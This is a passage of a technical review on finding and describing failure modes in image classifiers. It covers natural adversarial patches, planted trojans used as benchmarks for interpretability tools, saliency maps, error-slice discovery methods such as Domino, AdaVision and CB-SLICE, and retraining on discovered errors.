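2. Pass these and 265,457 natural pictures through the network, and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer.
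3. Choose the 300 natural pictures whose outputs are most similar to those of an optimised patch, leaving out any for which the target class is among the network's top ten predictions.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class the most.

The optimised patches therefore only guide the search, and every picture in the final set is natural. The network was a ResNet-18, and each patch covered about 15% of the picture.

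The search found effective patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of, including the three successful ones from 2021. In most cases, the patches had features similar to those people had picked earlier. This partly answers the objection that the objects reflected human imagination, because a program without a concept of a traffic light produced similar features.

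Casper and colleagues then ran the search on every ImageNet class, paired with each of the five classes the network most often confused it with. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. They defined the success rate as the share of pictures that received the target label with the patch, minus the share that received it without. Of the patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%.

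Many of the sets have an obvious theme. Cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs. They think other errors come from the way the network represents pictures. For example, black and white birds led to "killer whale", and red or orange cars led to "fiddler crab".

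For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centres of target-class photographs and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% reached a success rate of 50%. This shows how well pieces of the target class work, but not how much the optimised patches contribute to the search. Randomly chosen natural pictures, screened the same way, would be a better baseline for that. The number of optimised patches made little difference to the results, while screening more natural pictures improved them. They also appear to have measured success on the same 50 photographs per class that they used to choose the patches, which would make the rates somewhat too high.

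The search did much worse on classes that look different. Casper and colleagues chose ten kinds of clothing and ten traffic-related objects, because confusing them could matter for a vehicle that has to detect pedestrians. Only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the source photographs, whereas the optimised patches usually did. Either the search misses natural objects that would work, or much of what makes optimised patches effective is absent from natural pictures. If the second is right, even a visible patch can mislead people about the errors a classifier makes in ordinary use.

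The theme of a set of patches can also be hard to identify. Among the patches that made the network label redbones as vizslas, another breed of brown dog, several had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, and it was unclear which of these mattered. Other sets had no common theme. Some patches resembled the target class, such as pictures of African elephants that made the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants.

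If people can name a theme, such as cats, they could test it with photographs of cats that were not used in the search. A high error rate with these photographs would make it much less likely that the original patches worked because of an unnoticed detail. It would still not show how often cats and envelopes appear together outside an experiment.

### Planting faults with known causes

Descriptions of natural faults are hard to judge because nobody has the correct answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted trojans, which are faults deliberately trained into a model so that a known trigger causes a known error. They could then test whether a tool helped people identify the trigger.

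They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to implant 12 trojans of three kinds. For a patch trojan, they pasted a small image into about one training picture in 3,000 and changed the label. For a style trojan, they used style transfer, as in the earlier picture of a cat with elephant skin. For a natural-feature trojan, they relabelled some unaltered pictures that already contained a certain object. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was 2.9 percentage points lower after fine-tuning.

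| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers caused the chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji leads to "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on pictures of one class. For instance, a strawberry made the classifier answer "goose" only when added to a picture of a red wolf. The researchers produced this restriction by also adding strawberries to other pictures without changing their labels. These trojans resemble failures that depend on a combination of features, such as a bee with a traffic light.

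All nine tools produced pictures that should resemble the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which computes a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit in the network. TABOR was designed to recover trojan triggers, and another tool made adversarial patches pixel by pixel. The other three were the 2021 generator method, a version of it that retrained the generator, and SNAFUE.

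The study divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the results of a different tool, and the tenth saw the results of all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time on average. The generator methods, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualisation did best. Showing the results of all nine tools together worked slightly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

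A later report on a competition using the same benchmark gives the best result as 49%. People who guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the trigger would score 49% if they recognised it about 42% of the time. But people don't guess randomly, and Casper and colleagues suspect that some meaningless pictures happened to look more like the correct option than like the other options. Dujmović and colleagues had found the same problem with abstract patterns.

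None of the tools succeeded in general on style triggers, even though elephant skin caused the chosen error every time. This may be because a style affects the whole picture, while most of the tools build a compact pattern or object. People may also find it hard to recognise a style from the pictures a tool produces. All of these tools can therefore fail to help people find a fault, even when it is completely reliable and simple to describe.

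The tools were also given the wrong label that each trojan caused and, for half of the patch and style trojans, the source class. Someone looking for an unknown fault would lack this information. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 999,000 possible pairs of a correct label and a wrong one, and SNAFUE's large search covered 5,000 of these, about 0.5%.

Casper and colleagues caution that planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones, because training on trojans tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the error. They also note that 12 trojans cannot represent every kind of failure, and that the survey's design may have affected the results. A tool that scores well could therefore still miss natural faults, and a low score is only limited evidence that a tool is useless.

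### Saliency maps on the same faults

A saliency method marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a prediction. The picture of a network's gradient near the start is a simple example. Saliency methods need a picture to analyse, so they can't produce a trigger that nobody has seen. Casper and colleagues therefore tested them on an easier task, in which the pictures already contained the trigger.

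They tested 16 saliency methods on 100 pictures with patch triggers, using a ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG-19. For each picture, they calculated the correlation between the saliency map and the true position of the patch. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the network.

Most of the methods did little or no better than the edge detector. Five beat it on average, but only modestly. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes, beat it consistently. Occlusion has known weaknesses with very small or very large features, and with groups of features that act together.

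The edge detector is probably hard to beat here, since a colourful sticker contains many edges. Correlation with the whole patch may also underrate a map that marks only the part of the sticker the network uses. Still, a map that does no better than edge detection gives an engineer little reason to think it has found the cause. Even a perfect map would mark only one region in one picture. The engineer would still have to work out whether the cause was the object there, its colour or its texture, and then test the answer on other pictures.

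### Competitions and newer tests

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition based on the same benchmark. One team improved on the 49% record by refining the method that retrains the image generator. Across the 2023 study and the competition, several tools helped people find all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but not the style triggers.

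The competition also included four secret natural-feature trojans, which entrants could try to identify by any means. Two of the five entries had all four triggers right (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two had three right, and the entry that used SNAFUE had one. Some wrong answers were related to the target class. For the carrot, which made the network output "drum", the answers in two entries were a barrel and a basket. For the potted plant, which made it output "punching bag", one entry's answer was boxing gloves. These tools had apparently recovered what the network normally associates with the label instead of the planted fault.

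Both entries that named all four triggers compared the altered network with a clean one. One was the refined generator method. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the other, which tested the network's sensitivity to concepts given as words and looked for those that affected only the altered network. Comparing networks is a sensible way to find a trojan, but when a fault arises in ordinary training, there is no clean copy to compare with. The perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence about natural faults than they appear.

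Finding a trojan does not always require describing it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review several years of work for a US intelligence research agency. They call trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to the trigger, arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds. But detectors had to give the probability that a model contained a trojan, so one could succeed even if nobody could describe the trigger it recovered.

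Reese and colleagues also report "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models learn from ordinary data without an attacker's involvement, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker might exploit these just like planted triggers. This similarity supports using planted trojans as stand-ins for natural faults, although planted ones may still be easier to find.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a larger test with 130 models and 18 kinds of planted dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. An AI agent proposed a cue, generated or edited pictures to test it, and revised its description when the model's scores did not match it. Its descriptions predicted the scores better than those of earlier methods. When a model needed two cues at once, the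 agent found both in 80% of cases, but when either cue was enough, it found both in only 20%. These figures come from only five models of each kind.

The agent also examined models without planted faults. It found that CLIP gave higher scores for "teacher" when the background was a classroom, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving, gave higher scores to pedestrians at crosswalks. These descriptions are easy to understand, and the crosswalk effect could matter for safety. But Li and colleagues tested them by comparing scores on generated pictures. Establishing a failure mode would require counting how many pedestrians YOLOv8 misses in real photographs with and without a crosswalk.

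## Finding and describing groups of errors

An engineer can also start with the errors a classifier makes on ordinary images and look for what those images have in common. An error slice is a group of images that share a characteristic and on which a model performs unusually badly. Once someone describes the characteristic in words, researchers can test it as a candidate failure mode on new images. People have labelled such characteristics by hand for ImageNet, but this is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

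A model with high average accuracy can still make serious errors on one slice of the data. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some rely on seeing a chest drain, which doctors usually insert as treatment. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, an error that could be fatal.

### Domino: grouping errors in an existing dataset

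Domino works in three steps. It first uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each picture in a labelled test set into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP also turns text into embeddings in the same space and places each picture close to captions that fit it, so pictures with similar content tend to lie close together.

The second step sorts the pictures into groups. Each group has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program looks for the groups that best fit the data by maximising

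sum over pictures i of log [ sum over groups j of P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

Here zᵢ is the picture's embedding, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions affect the grouping. The program groups pictures by content alone when γ is 0 and mainly by type of error when γ is very large, in which case the pictures in a group may have little else in common.

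In an invented example, a classifier wrongly predicts "bird" for a photograph of an empty sky. Based on its embedding alone, the photograph has a 60% probability of belonging to group A and a 40% probability of belonging to group B. The classifier predicts "bird" for 10% of the pictures in group A and 90% of those in group B, and the groups are otherwise alike. With γ at 0, the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%. With γ at 1, each is multiplied by the group's rate of "bird" predictions, which gives 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B. The photograph then has an 86% probability of belonging to B, where the classifier makes the same mistake on similar pictures.

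In the third step, the program describes each group. It takes the group's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves whatever distinguishes the group from the class as a whole. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches this difference.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made a subclass rare in the training data, linked an incidental cue to the label, or gave many members of a subclass wrong labels. They trained a real model in some settings, but simulated the predictions in others because a real model might also have slices that nobody knew about.

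Domino identified 36% of the known slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. For photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first for 35% of the rare subclasses, 41% of the linked cues and 39% of the subclasses with wrong labels. These are good results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices, even though the researchers had built each one around a single clear concept.

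The test also showed that finding slices did not always require a shared image-text space. With models trained on photographs, embeddings from a network that had not learned from text located the slices as well as CLIP's did, and both did much better than the internal outputs of the classifier under study. For slices caused by a linked cue, a simple baseline that sorted pictures by correct and predicted label did better than Domino's clustering. This may be because such a cue tends to push errors towards one label, so sorting by label already finds much of the group.

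### A direction for each class's errors

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also use CLIP embeddings, but draw a boundary instead of forming clusters. For each class, they train a linear classifier to separate the pictures the original model got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the failure direction, and the further a picture lies along it, the harder it should be for the model. The linear classifier's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on measures how consistent the errors are, because it will predict errors poorly if they have nothing in common.

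To describe a direction, the researchers compare a general caption r, such as "a photo of a person", with a more specific caption c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They compute

(c − r) / ‖c − r‖₂

from the two embeddings and check how closely the result aligns with the failure direction. Subtracting r isolates the moustache, because everything else in the two captions is the same.

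One test of the method used a model that sorted faces into "old" and "young". The training data contained too many old men and young women, so the model struggled with old women and young men. These two groups made up 33% of the data but 89% of the pictures that the method flagged as likely errors.

In another test, they took 20 groups of classes from CIFAR-100 and removed most of the training pictures for one class in each group, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption for that class as the hardest in 80% of the groups. Each list had only five captions, so a random choice would be right 20% of the time.

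When Jain and colleagues applied the method to a weak CIFAR-10 classifier with no planted fault, it identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard to classify. Descriptions like these are easy to understand and test. However, the method gives only one direction per class, while Domino can return several groups. A single direction could blend several unrelated problems.

Both methods need enough errors to group. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on bananas makes about five errors there. With so few pictures, a shared feature such as a blue tablecloth may be a coincidence.

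### Generating pictures to test a description

Wiles and colleagues avoided this shortage by generating pictures with Imagen, a text-to-image program. They started with the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. They counted only serious errors, in which none of the network's top three labels was the correct class or a closely related one. They could then group these errors by wrong label and by similarity.

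Flamingo, a captioning program, described the misclassified flies in several short sentences. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. Imagen produced new pictures from this caption, and the researchers measured the error rate again. They also tested each sentence separately and tried dropping adjectives, which left "it is on a flower".

The table gives the results for three classes that they chose at random. They picked the wrong labels by hand.

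| Class and added description | Wrong label studied | Rate of that label, before and after | Rate of all serious errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | Snow leopard | 0.00022%, 0.0032% | 0.11%, 0.64% |
| Fly, on a flower | Bee | 0.0014%, 0.72% | 0.48%, 4.11% |
| Crayfish, in a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047%, 1.73% | 0.93%, 6.31% |

The flower made the fly-to-bee error 497 times as common, but the network still labelled only about one in 140 generated images of a fly on a flower as a bee. The ninefold rise in all serious errors matters more to someone who uses the classifier, and less than a fifth of those errors were "bee" labels.

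The figure of 497 is also imprecise. The researchers generated pictures until 20 in each group had received the chosen wrong label, which took about 1.4 million pictures of ordinary flies and 2,800 of flies on flowers. With so few errors, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 270 and 920. It is much more certain that flies on flowers receive the wrong label more often. In ten repeated runs, their error rate averaged 0.58%, while the researchers found no such errors among ordinary flies in up to 20,000 pictures per run.

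The search does not necessarily find the best description. A green background raised the rate at which the network labelled Persian cats as snow leopards. When the researchers tried snow instead, that rate was five times higher, and serious errors of all kinds reached 8.15%. The search had missed this, probably because the generator seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt specifies it.

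The fly error also appeared in two vision transformers, though less strongly. The flower raised the rate 114-fold in one, to only 0.023%, and 13.5-fold in the other, to only 0.0027%. The same failure mode can therefore occur in several architectures but be much more frequent in some than in others.

### Mistakes by the generator

An apparent classification error can occur because the image generator did not produce the requested object. Wiles and colleagues inspected 2,000 generated pictures from 200 classes and found that 3.95% did not show the requested class. In 1.45%, the object was not closely related to that class. For example, a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced a picture of the lemon with no visible saltshaker.

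The 1.45% rate is twice the rate at which the classifier labelled flies on flowers as bees. If the generator sometimes draws a bee when the prompt asks for a fly on a flower, the method counts the classifier's correct label as an error. This seems possible, because the generator learned from captioned pictures and may also associate flowers with bees. An average rate over 200 classes doesn't show how often this happens with this prompt.

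An image generator may also draw the right object badly. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) reports that generators can produce distorted pictures from ordinary random starting values, and that these values form connected regions in which every sample gives a similar distortion. A classifier that fails on a generated fly with fused wings and legs may still classify real flies correctly.

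Generated pictures can also be too easy. The ResNet-50 misclassified 8% of the ImageNet test pictures of flies but 0.48% of the generated ones, perhaps because Imagen draws typical flies in clear view. Error rates on generated pictures are useful for comparing two descriptions, but they don't estimate how often the classifier will fail in ordinary use.

The best check is to use real photographs. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs from Google Images for each of four searches. The network labelled two of the 30 flies on flowers as bees, and none of the 30 ordinary flies. It labelled four of the 30 crayfish in nets as chainlink fences, and none of the 30 ordinary crayfish. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence. If the flower made no difference, both bee errors would still fall among the flower photographs about one time in four. If the net made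 no difference, all four crayfish errors would fall among the net photographs about one time in 18.

A larger check covered 36 other descriptions, with up to 100 photographs per search and five copies of ResNet-50. For 30 descriptions, the networks never gave the predicted wrong label, with or without the added condition. For the other six, they gave it more often when the condition was added. The networks labelled 1.1% of robins as hummingbirds but 10.3% of flying robins, and 5.8% of jeeps as snowploughs but 21.9% of jeeps parked in snow. The researchers downloaded these photographs automatically, so some may not match the search, and a jeep in the snow may have a plough attached. Even so, an error rate of around one in five on real photographs would give an engineer a clear reason to act.

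### Searching with a person in the loop

Generated descriptions can be wrong or trivial, and a person can often notice this at once. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets a person direct the search. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and the tool finds matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion pictures with text. It runs the model on them, and the user marks some of the results as correct, incorrect or off topic.

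The next search combines the topic's embedding with the embeddings of up to three pictures, mostly ones the model got wrong. Each round therefore moves towards pictures that resemble the known errors while staying close to the topic. A small classifier trained on the user's marks moves likely errors to the top of the list. The language model GPT-3 suggests new topics, such as unusual conditions that would make an object hard to see.

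In the main user study, 40 people with graduate training in machine learning tested models that classify pictures, detect objects or write captions. Each person used the full tool and a version without the adaptive features, for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many errors with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two distinct groups of errors with the full tool, compared with one person using the simpler version.

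Participants found that a large vision transformer associated kitchen countertops with the label "microwave" and witches' hats with "cauldron". They also found that a commercial object detector from Google missed stop signs partly covered by snow, which matters in practice because cars encounter such signs.

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes. They took the AdaVision topics from the user study where they could and ran the remaining sessions themselves. For each topic, they found 50 new pictures that matched its description and measured how often the model failed.

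| Source of the topic | Failure rate, large vision transformer | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| General description, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The researchers report that the topics people found had two to three times the failure rate of those from automatic clustering, and in the table the ratio for the vision transformer is slightly higher than that. People had looked for errors only in the transformer, but their topics also had a high failure rate on ResNet-50, which shows that the topics carry over to another model. The Domino figures exclude topics that made no sense or did not mention the class, which were 62% of the topics from one captioning method and 33% from the other. One such description was "a photo of setup by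 banana".

The comparison does not isolate the value of a person's judgement, because AdaVision could search five billion pictures while Domino had only the ImageNet validation pictures. The researchers also kept the five AdaVision topics per class that had produced the most failures. They tested these topics on new pictures, so the earlier failures did not directly inflate the rates. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same collection to search.

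### Whether people describe the right group

Domino's designers expected people to look at a group of errors and work out what the errors had in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the resulting descriptions are correct. Fifteen participants saw groups of pictures in which an object detector had often missed an object. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of errors. For each group, participants described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on.

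To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find new pictures that might fit it and confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matches was lower than its accuracy on a sample of the whole class by more than a threshold, for example 20 percentage points. This criterion is close to the definition of a failure mode, and the test is harder than the survey on planted trojans, in which people chose the trigger from eight options.

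People formed correct descriptions more often from groups made by Domino or PlaneSpot than from random errors. But some descriptions were still wrong, and different people often described the same group differently. Johnson and colleagues also found no significant link between how many pictures in a group fitted a description and whether the description was correct. This result suggests that it can be misleading to judge methods by how much the pictures in a group have in common, as many earlier studies did.

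A feature may be common among the errors only because it is common in the whole class, as snow is in photographs of shovels. A person who sees only the errors can't tell whether the feature is more common in them than in the rest of the class.

The study was small, and its check relied on the pictures that CLIP ranked as the best matches for a description, which may not represent all the pictures that fit it. Still, the study supports using new pictures, as Wiles and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did. AdaVision also shows users many pictures the model gets right, so they can drop or change a description before settling on it.

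### Explanations that use the model's own concepts

A description can predict errors on new pictures without naming their cause. For example, a classifier might confuse flies on flowers with bees because of the petals, or because photographers take such pictures from closer up. Domino and failure directions also get their descriptions from CLIP, not from the classifier that made the errors.

Wiles and colleagues looked for the causes of errors by comparing misclassified generated images with the training images. In one case, a vision transformer labelled a mushroom, pictured with a hand and grass, as a snail. The ten training images with the most similar outputs in the network's second-to-last layer were all snails, and they also showed human skin and grass, while the ten most similar mushroom images did not. This suggests that the hand and the grass misled the network, but the researchers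 did not test this by removing them.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses concept-bottleneck models, which make such tests easier. These models first predict a list of named concepts, such as a bird's size or wing colour, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Researchers can therefore overwrite one concept and calculate exactly how the class prediction changes.

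Their method, also called CB-SLICE, first looks for the concepts with the most influence on misclassified pictures. If the model gives a concept the probability c, its score is

T = (1 − c) · D( ŷ with the concept absent ‖ ŷ ) + c · D( ŷ with the concept present ‖ ŷ )

where ŷ is the original list of class probabilities and D measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. D is 0 if the two lists are identical.

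Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 0.7 and "landbird" with 0.3, and gives the concept "lake in the background" a probability of 0.8. Setting the concept to absent changes the class probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a D of 0.53. Setting it to present changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a D of 0.03. The score is 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 0.13. A concept that has no effect on the prediction scores 0.

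The program then groups the misclassified pictures by their most influential concepts, favouring groups in which the model makes the same mistakes about the same concepts. Finally, it overwrites each concept again to find which ones most affect whether a picture belongs to its group, and uses those concepts as the explanation.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known slices. Waterbirds contains the birds on mismatched backgrounds described earlier. In CelebA, a set of face images, the slices were men with blond hair and women with heavy make-up. In MetaShift, they were cats outdoors and dogs indoors. The task in MNIST-Sum is to add two handwritten digits, and the researchers made certain pairs rare or coloured most of their examples red.

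The table gives two measures for concept-bottleneck models whose two parts the researchers trained together. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten most typical pictures in a discovered group that belong to the matching known slice. Purity is the share of all pictures in the group that belong to that slice.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE, precision at 10 | Domino, precision at 10 | CB-SLICE, purity | Domino, purity |
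|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

CB-SLICE's advantage in purity is especially large. A group's ten most typical pictures may fit a description even when hundreds of others in the group do not, and CB-SLICE reduces this problem. Part of the advantage probably comes from grouping only misclassified pictures, whereas Domino also includes correctly classified ones.

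The explanations can be more specific than the known slices. In Waterbirds, the concept-bottleneck model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, even though networks are usually said to mistake landbirds for waterbirds when the background is water. CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the model had wrongly predicted that the bird was medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, as were nearly 100% of those by a lake. The wrong size and the lake together therefore explain these errors better than the lake alone.

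In other groups, the model had every important concept right but still gave the wrong class. In CelebA, for example, only about 1.5% of the men had blond hair and did not have a big nose, compared with about 22% of the women. The second part of the model had seen too few such men to learn the right answer. An engineer would respond by collecting more pictures of such men, not by trying to predict hair colour better.

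These explanations don't cover how the model arrives at its concepts. For example, CB-SLICE can show that the model misidentified a bird because it got the size wrong, but not why the first part of the model misjudged the size. That part is an ordinary neural network, and the water in the background might have affected its estimate. The researchers also judged the explanations mainly from examples and didn't measure whether people could use them to predict new errors.

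The main limitation is that the method works only on concept-bottleneck models and needs a suitable list of concepts. In all four tests, the list included the cues behind the planted faults, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. In practice, a list might leave out the cue behind the errors. An engineer could build a concept-bottleneck model on top of an existing network, but the explanation would then describe the new model, which might make different errors from the original.

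### Errors on objects within a picture

In object detection, one photograph can contain ten bicycles that a model finds and one that it misses, so grouping whole photographs can hide what the missed objects have in common. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups errors by object. A language model proposes possible conditions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a second model scores how well each object fits them. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

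Precision at 10 was 0.73 on a benchmark of expert-defined slices, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. The benchmark is cleaner than real data because Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with correct answers. This removed the unrelated errors that could have lowered a method's score if it grouped them.

They also tested ordinary classifiers and reported a precision at 10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues reported only 0.53 for Domino with an ordinary network on the same dataset. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched pictures from the training data, where birds seldom have mismatched backgrounds, instead of the official validation set, where such birds are common. An engineer who doesn't know about a fault is more likely to have pictures like those in the training data, so high scores on the official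 set may be too optimistic.

### Retraining on the errors

If a description identifies a real weakness, training on more pictures that fit it should reduce the errors. Wiles and colleagues tried this on a vision transformer, using 9,536 generated pictures that a network of this type had misclassified. They trained it on 80% of these pictures, mixed with ordinary ImageNet pictures, and kept the other 20% for testing. Accuracy on the test pictures rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 82.6% to 82.1%.

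This shows that the network could learn to classify such pictures, but not that retraining reduces its errors on pictures from other sources. The training and test pictures came from the same generator, which had made many pictures from each caption, so the test pictures may have closely resembled the training ones. A better test would measure whether the retrained network also makes fewer errors on photographs of the same scenes.

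In a more demanding test, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their large vision transformer on 600 pictures, 20 from each of the 30 AdaVision topics, and compared the result with fine-tuning on 600 general pictures of the same classes from the same source. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Test pictures | Before | After general pictures | After AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
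| New pictures of the topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| New pictures of the topics, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Related topics with other correct labels | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The same six classes in five shifted test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

The retraining fixed most of the errors, and the improvement carried over to photographs from another source. But the general pictures produced more than half of the gain on LAION-5B, so much of the original problem may have been too little training on that kind of picture. The remaining gain of about nine points is better evidence that the specific topics mattered.

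The third row shows whether retraining taught the model a harmful shortcut. A model that mislabels bananas on kitchen countertops as microwaves could avoid the error by never predicting "microwave" in a kitchen. The researchers also tested kitchens with real microwaves, and accuracy on these and similar topics did not fall. The experiment covered only six classes and one round of retraining, so it doesn't show whether new errors would appear after many such repairs.

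Jain and colleagues used failure directions to choose extra training pictures from a larger collection. On CIFAR-100, this improved accuracy on the depleted classes more than choosing pictures at random or by the model's confidence, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. For object detection, Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to bicycles partly hidden by people. The standard precision score for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on all the bicycle pictures.

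Methods that were better at finding groups of errors did not always produce better repairs. When Zhang and colleagues retrained classifiers with slices from four methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged only from 88.9% to 90.4%, and results for the same method varied by about that much between runs. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 88.2%. Konforti and colleagues left repair to future work, so it is unclear whether their more specific explanations would help an engineer fix a model.
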